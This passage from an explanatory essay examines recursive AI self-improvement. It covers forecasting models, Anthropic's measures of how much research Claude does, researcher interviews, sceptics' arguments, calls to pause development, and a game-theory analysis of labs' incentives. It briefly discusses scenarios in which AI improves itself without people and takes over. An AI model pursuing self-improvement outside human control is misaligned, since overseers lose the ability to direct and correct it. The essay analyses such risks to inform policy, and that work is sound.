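Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of researchers, and the original r would apply again. How far this works depends on whether findings from small models hold for the largest ones. Ho and Whitfill want researchers to test that directly. They also suggest randomly varying research teams' computing budgets and comparing how much the teams discover, though they do not expect experiments to settle everything.

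Davidson and Houlden turned such assumptions into a forecast. Their model holds computing power constant and has three main uncertain inputs: the initial speed-up from automation, r, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They put that limit between six and sixteen factors of ten away, and admit that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork. After running the model many times with different values, they estimated about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that ten years would.

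A reader of the forecast objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the mathematics would make the results look better supported than they were. That complaint is fair for the percentages, but the model is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Both r and the supply of computing power for experiments matter a great deal.

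Models like these also focus more on AI becoming cheaper and more numerous than on it becoming more intelligent. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could at any point work on raising intelligence instead. Ho and Whitfill are less sure which way accounting for intelligence would change the result. More intelligent researchers might be worth far more than additional ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little. But measured intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so using it as the output would lower r.

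### How long one round takes

Ord's August 2026 paper questions a different assumption in these models, that improvement is continuous. Companies improve their AI in steps, and training a new model can take months. Ord's model adds up the separate rounds of improvement and the time each takes.

Capability can become infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. Solomonoff's doublings meet this condition because each takes half as long as the last. Rounds that take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their total time grows without limit. If every round takes at least some fixed time, however short, capability stays finite at every date, no matter how large the gain per round. If the rounds shrink fast enough, even small and diminishing gains are sufficient, provided they add up without limit.

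This makes a true mathematical singularity much less likely than the growth equation implies, but growth could still be too fast to leave people much time to respond. Suppose a machine starts with capability 1 and gains the square of its current capability in every round, with each round taking a month. Its capability would always be finite, but it would rise from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in four months.

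Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would first be exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI took over the work, each round of improvement would take less time and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster. It would level off as capability approached some limit. The shortest possible round depends on the kind of improvement. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines may take decades, while developing better methods for a model's main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly because the underlying model stays the same.

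He therefore suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report how long their rounds take. This would give useful early warning, because a company could see its rounds getting shorter before anyone could agree on how intelligent its machines were.

Ord's result also limits what any measurement can prove. Capability that grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would never reach infinity, even if the pattern continued indefinitely, though it might look like the start of growth that would. A process whose returns are below the threshold today might also pass it later. Ord would count a measured value above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, because what matters is how returns behave over the whole period of growth.

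The choice of measure can also mislead. The evaluation group METR uses a popular measure called the time horizon, which is roughly how long a task an AI can complete, judged by the time the task takes a skilled person. Ord compares it to the average time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes on the tasks in the test, even if it can do nothing else.

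### What Anthropic measured

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published an essay on AI systems that build their successors. Press reports differ on how much of the company's code Claude was writing by then. The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder ran *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Either figure would be a remarkable change, but the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure the pace of research. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the new bottleneck.

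Anthropic described this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Engelbart's team had run into the same limit.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that tried to measure all of its AI research and development. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If those models overrate Claude's role, the 26 percent is too high, although a constant bias could not by itself explain such a steep rise. Outsiders would need to rate a sample of the same work to check the models' ratings.

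The index measures shares of work, not speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with work that people lead would raise that figure, but some of the work Claude leads may be work nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, which would lower it. The index is therefore compatible with Anthropic's other finding that month, that AI had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration in the company's progress.

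The share also can't keep rising this steeply for long, because it can't exceed 100 percent. The last part of the work may be by far the hardest to hand over to AI, especially if it consists of choosing what to work on and judging whether a result is any good. But if AI takes over that part too, Amdahl's law would no longer limit the speed-up, which could then be far larger than the earlier figures suggest.

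Cunningham and others, also writing in September 2026, judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy, this would put the multiplication factor below 1, but it doesn't show how far AI research was from becoming self-sustaining.

People outside the companies have little evidence of how much AI has sped up AI research. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, dated 10 November 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a simple test he ran as an ordinary user. In a single general request, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success, though the model was far weaker than the AI that built it. Conitzer took this as evidence that AI can carry out many of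 the necessary steps, but said it does not show that an AI can design a better successor by itself.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

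That proportion is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 took part. They found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through personal recommendations and professional contacts, including a training programme for AI-safety researchers. The sample therefore probably overrepresents people who had already thought about the danger. The interviews are better evidence of why informed people disagree.

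Most participants expected AI to progress from helping with programming to carrying out whole research projects, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The companies' researchers have better information because they see unreleased systems, but they also work where belief in rapid progress is normal and profitable. We can't tell from the interviews which of these explains the difference.

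Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research, and half of them expected companies to keep it for themselves. Such a system might be worth more doing research inside the company than answering customers' questions. Others thought companies would have to release it to earn revenue and impress investors. If the first group is right, the public will see the effects of automated research late, and only the companies will be able to make the most important measurements.

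### The case that the loop will stall

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews laboratory attempts at self-improvement, which have mostly stalled so far. When a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds. Without an outside check on what is correct, models often fail to fix their mistakes, and revision can make the answers worse. A program called the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite the code that directs its own work, but it still depends on human-designed tests to identify which changes are improvements.

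Good noticed in 1959 that a learning machine needs such a test. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can recognise an improvement in every case. They suggest that lasting self-improvement also requires a machine to have an adequate description of its own workings, which current language models appear to lack. Another hazard is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety in the original data.

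These results are evidence against the idea that a machine could keep improving itself without outside correction. They are weaker evidence against the loop inside an AI company, where new models learn from fresh data and face real-world tests. Human engineers can't recognise every improvement but still make many, so the proof is not a barrier in practice. People also build better AI without a description of how their own brains work, so an AI might not need a description of itself to design a successor.

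El Louadi raised a different objection in 2025. If an explosion were under way, he argued, each improvement should take less effort as AI took over the work, but companies' costs had kept rising as fast as capability or faster. Rising effort doesn't rule out an explosion, though, because growth also accelerates in the example with r = 2, where each doubling takes more work than the last. His better point is that people and companies were still supplying the growth in effort. As long as they are, we can't tell from rapid progress alone whether it could continue without them.

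The sceptics therefore have good evidence that no explosion had started by the autumn of 2026. Their case that none will start is weaker, because it relies mainly on bottlenecks, such as the need for computing power to run experiments and for reliable tests of improvement. Nobody has yet measured how much these bottlenecks will slow progress once AI does most of the research.

### Calls to slow down first

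As AI took over more of the work, the argument that some things must be right before self-improvement begins returned in a new form. In its June essay, Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which the company thought unlikely because it saw no sign of progress levelling off. In the second, gains continue, people keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI improves itself without people. Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and to verify that everyone had complied.

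Three other appeals followed within a few months, each with a different first priority. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for slower progress. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". His first step was to place outside evaluators inside the AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. His later steps, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, depend on agreement. A paper by 22 authors, also published in September, began with the tools that companies and governments would need to coordinate.

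In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted a design for a friendly goal system first, and he opposed both regulation and delay. The 2026 appeals prioritized time, information and agreement over any particular design for the machine's goals.

The change makes sense partly because the expected builders are now a few large companies rather than a small team, and evaluators can find and visit those companies. The companies also improve their systems in rounds that outsiders could time. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes limits on how much capability may increase in a month and compulsory pauses at certain levels, neither of which would have meant much for the seed AI imagined in 2001.

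Outside evaluators would also partly answer Yudkowsky's complaint that inspectors could not check what mattered. They still can't reliably judge a machine's values, but they can check how much of the research AI is doing, how long each round takes and whether the company follows its own safety rules. Nearly all the participants Field and colleagues interviewed favoured measures to increase transparency, but they were divided over fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments.

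Whether companies or countries would keep to an agreement depends on what they believe about the danger. Conitzer works this out with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, and each process that starts does an expected damage of d to both players. Conitzer compares the case in which two processes do twice the damage of one with the case in which a second process adds no further danger, perhaps because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. His payoffs lead to these outcomes:

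| Expected damage d | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds no danger |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Both start, and each gains ½ | Both start, and each gains ¾ |
| ¾ | Both start, and each loses ½ | Both start, and each gains ¼ |
| 1½ | Neither starts | Each starts only if it expects the other to |

When the damage adds up and d is ¾, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. An agreement not to start then needs enforcement, because each side is tempted to break it.

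In the bottom right case, by contrast, a player has no reason to start if the other doesn't, since starting would cost it ½. But a player who expects the other to start might as well start too and collect the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles regardless, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. An agreement here mainly needs a way to reassure each player that the other won't start, which inspectors could provide.

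The reassurance fails if the players disagree about the danger. A player who believes that d is ¼ will start whatever anyone else does, and in the bottom right case the more worried player's best reply is to start as well. Persuading the most optimistic developer may therefore matter more than persuading the average one. Yudkowsky's 2001 objection to the word "we" still has force, but in this game it is strongest when people disagree about the risk or expect to profit despite it.

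A slowdown also needs criteria for ending it. In October 2026, at an event organised by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that was asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. One member withdrew because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for people. Someone wanted assurance that the AI would not send out probes and take over most of the universe, and Conitzer did not think the request was a joke.

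He concluded that the members imagined different outcomes. Some pictured a much stronger version of present AI that still worked mainly through computers. Others pictured machines that would run factories and build robots but reason in ways people could follow. The most extreme possibility was a machine whose thinking people could not understand, so that asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog which country to move to. In its June essay, Anthropic seems to expect something milder than the second or third outcome. It said that recursive improvement alone would not suggest an immediate change in how industry, society or markets work, because clinical trials and elections would still take as long as they do now. In 1998, Hanson had made a similar point about how slowly ideas spread.

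One popular suggestion for using the extra time is to have AI do alignment research too. Conitzer thinks some help from AI is sensible, but he sees a contradiction in automating the work completely, because building the AI that takes over would be the last alignment research people ever do, and any mistakes in that work would pass to everything that follows. Yudkowsky's 2001 demand would then apply to the very AI that is supposed to meet it. Conitzer's impression was that even the people most enthusiastic about automating alignment research did not feel ready for recursive self-improvement.
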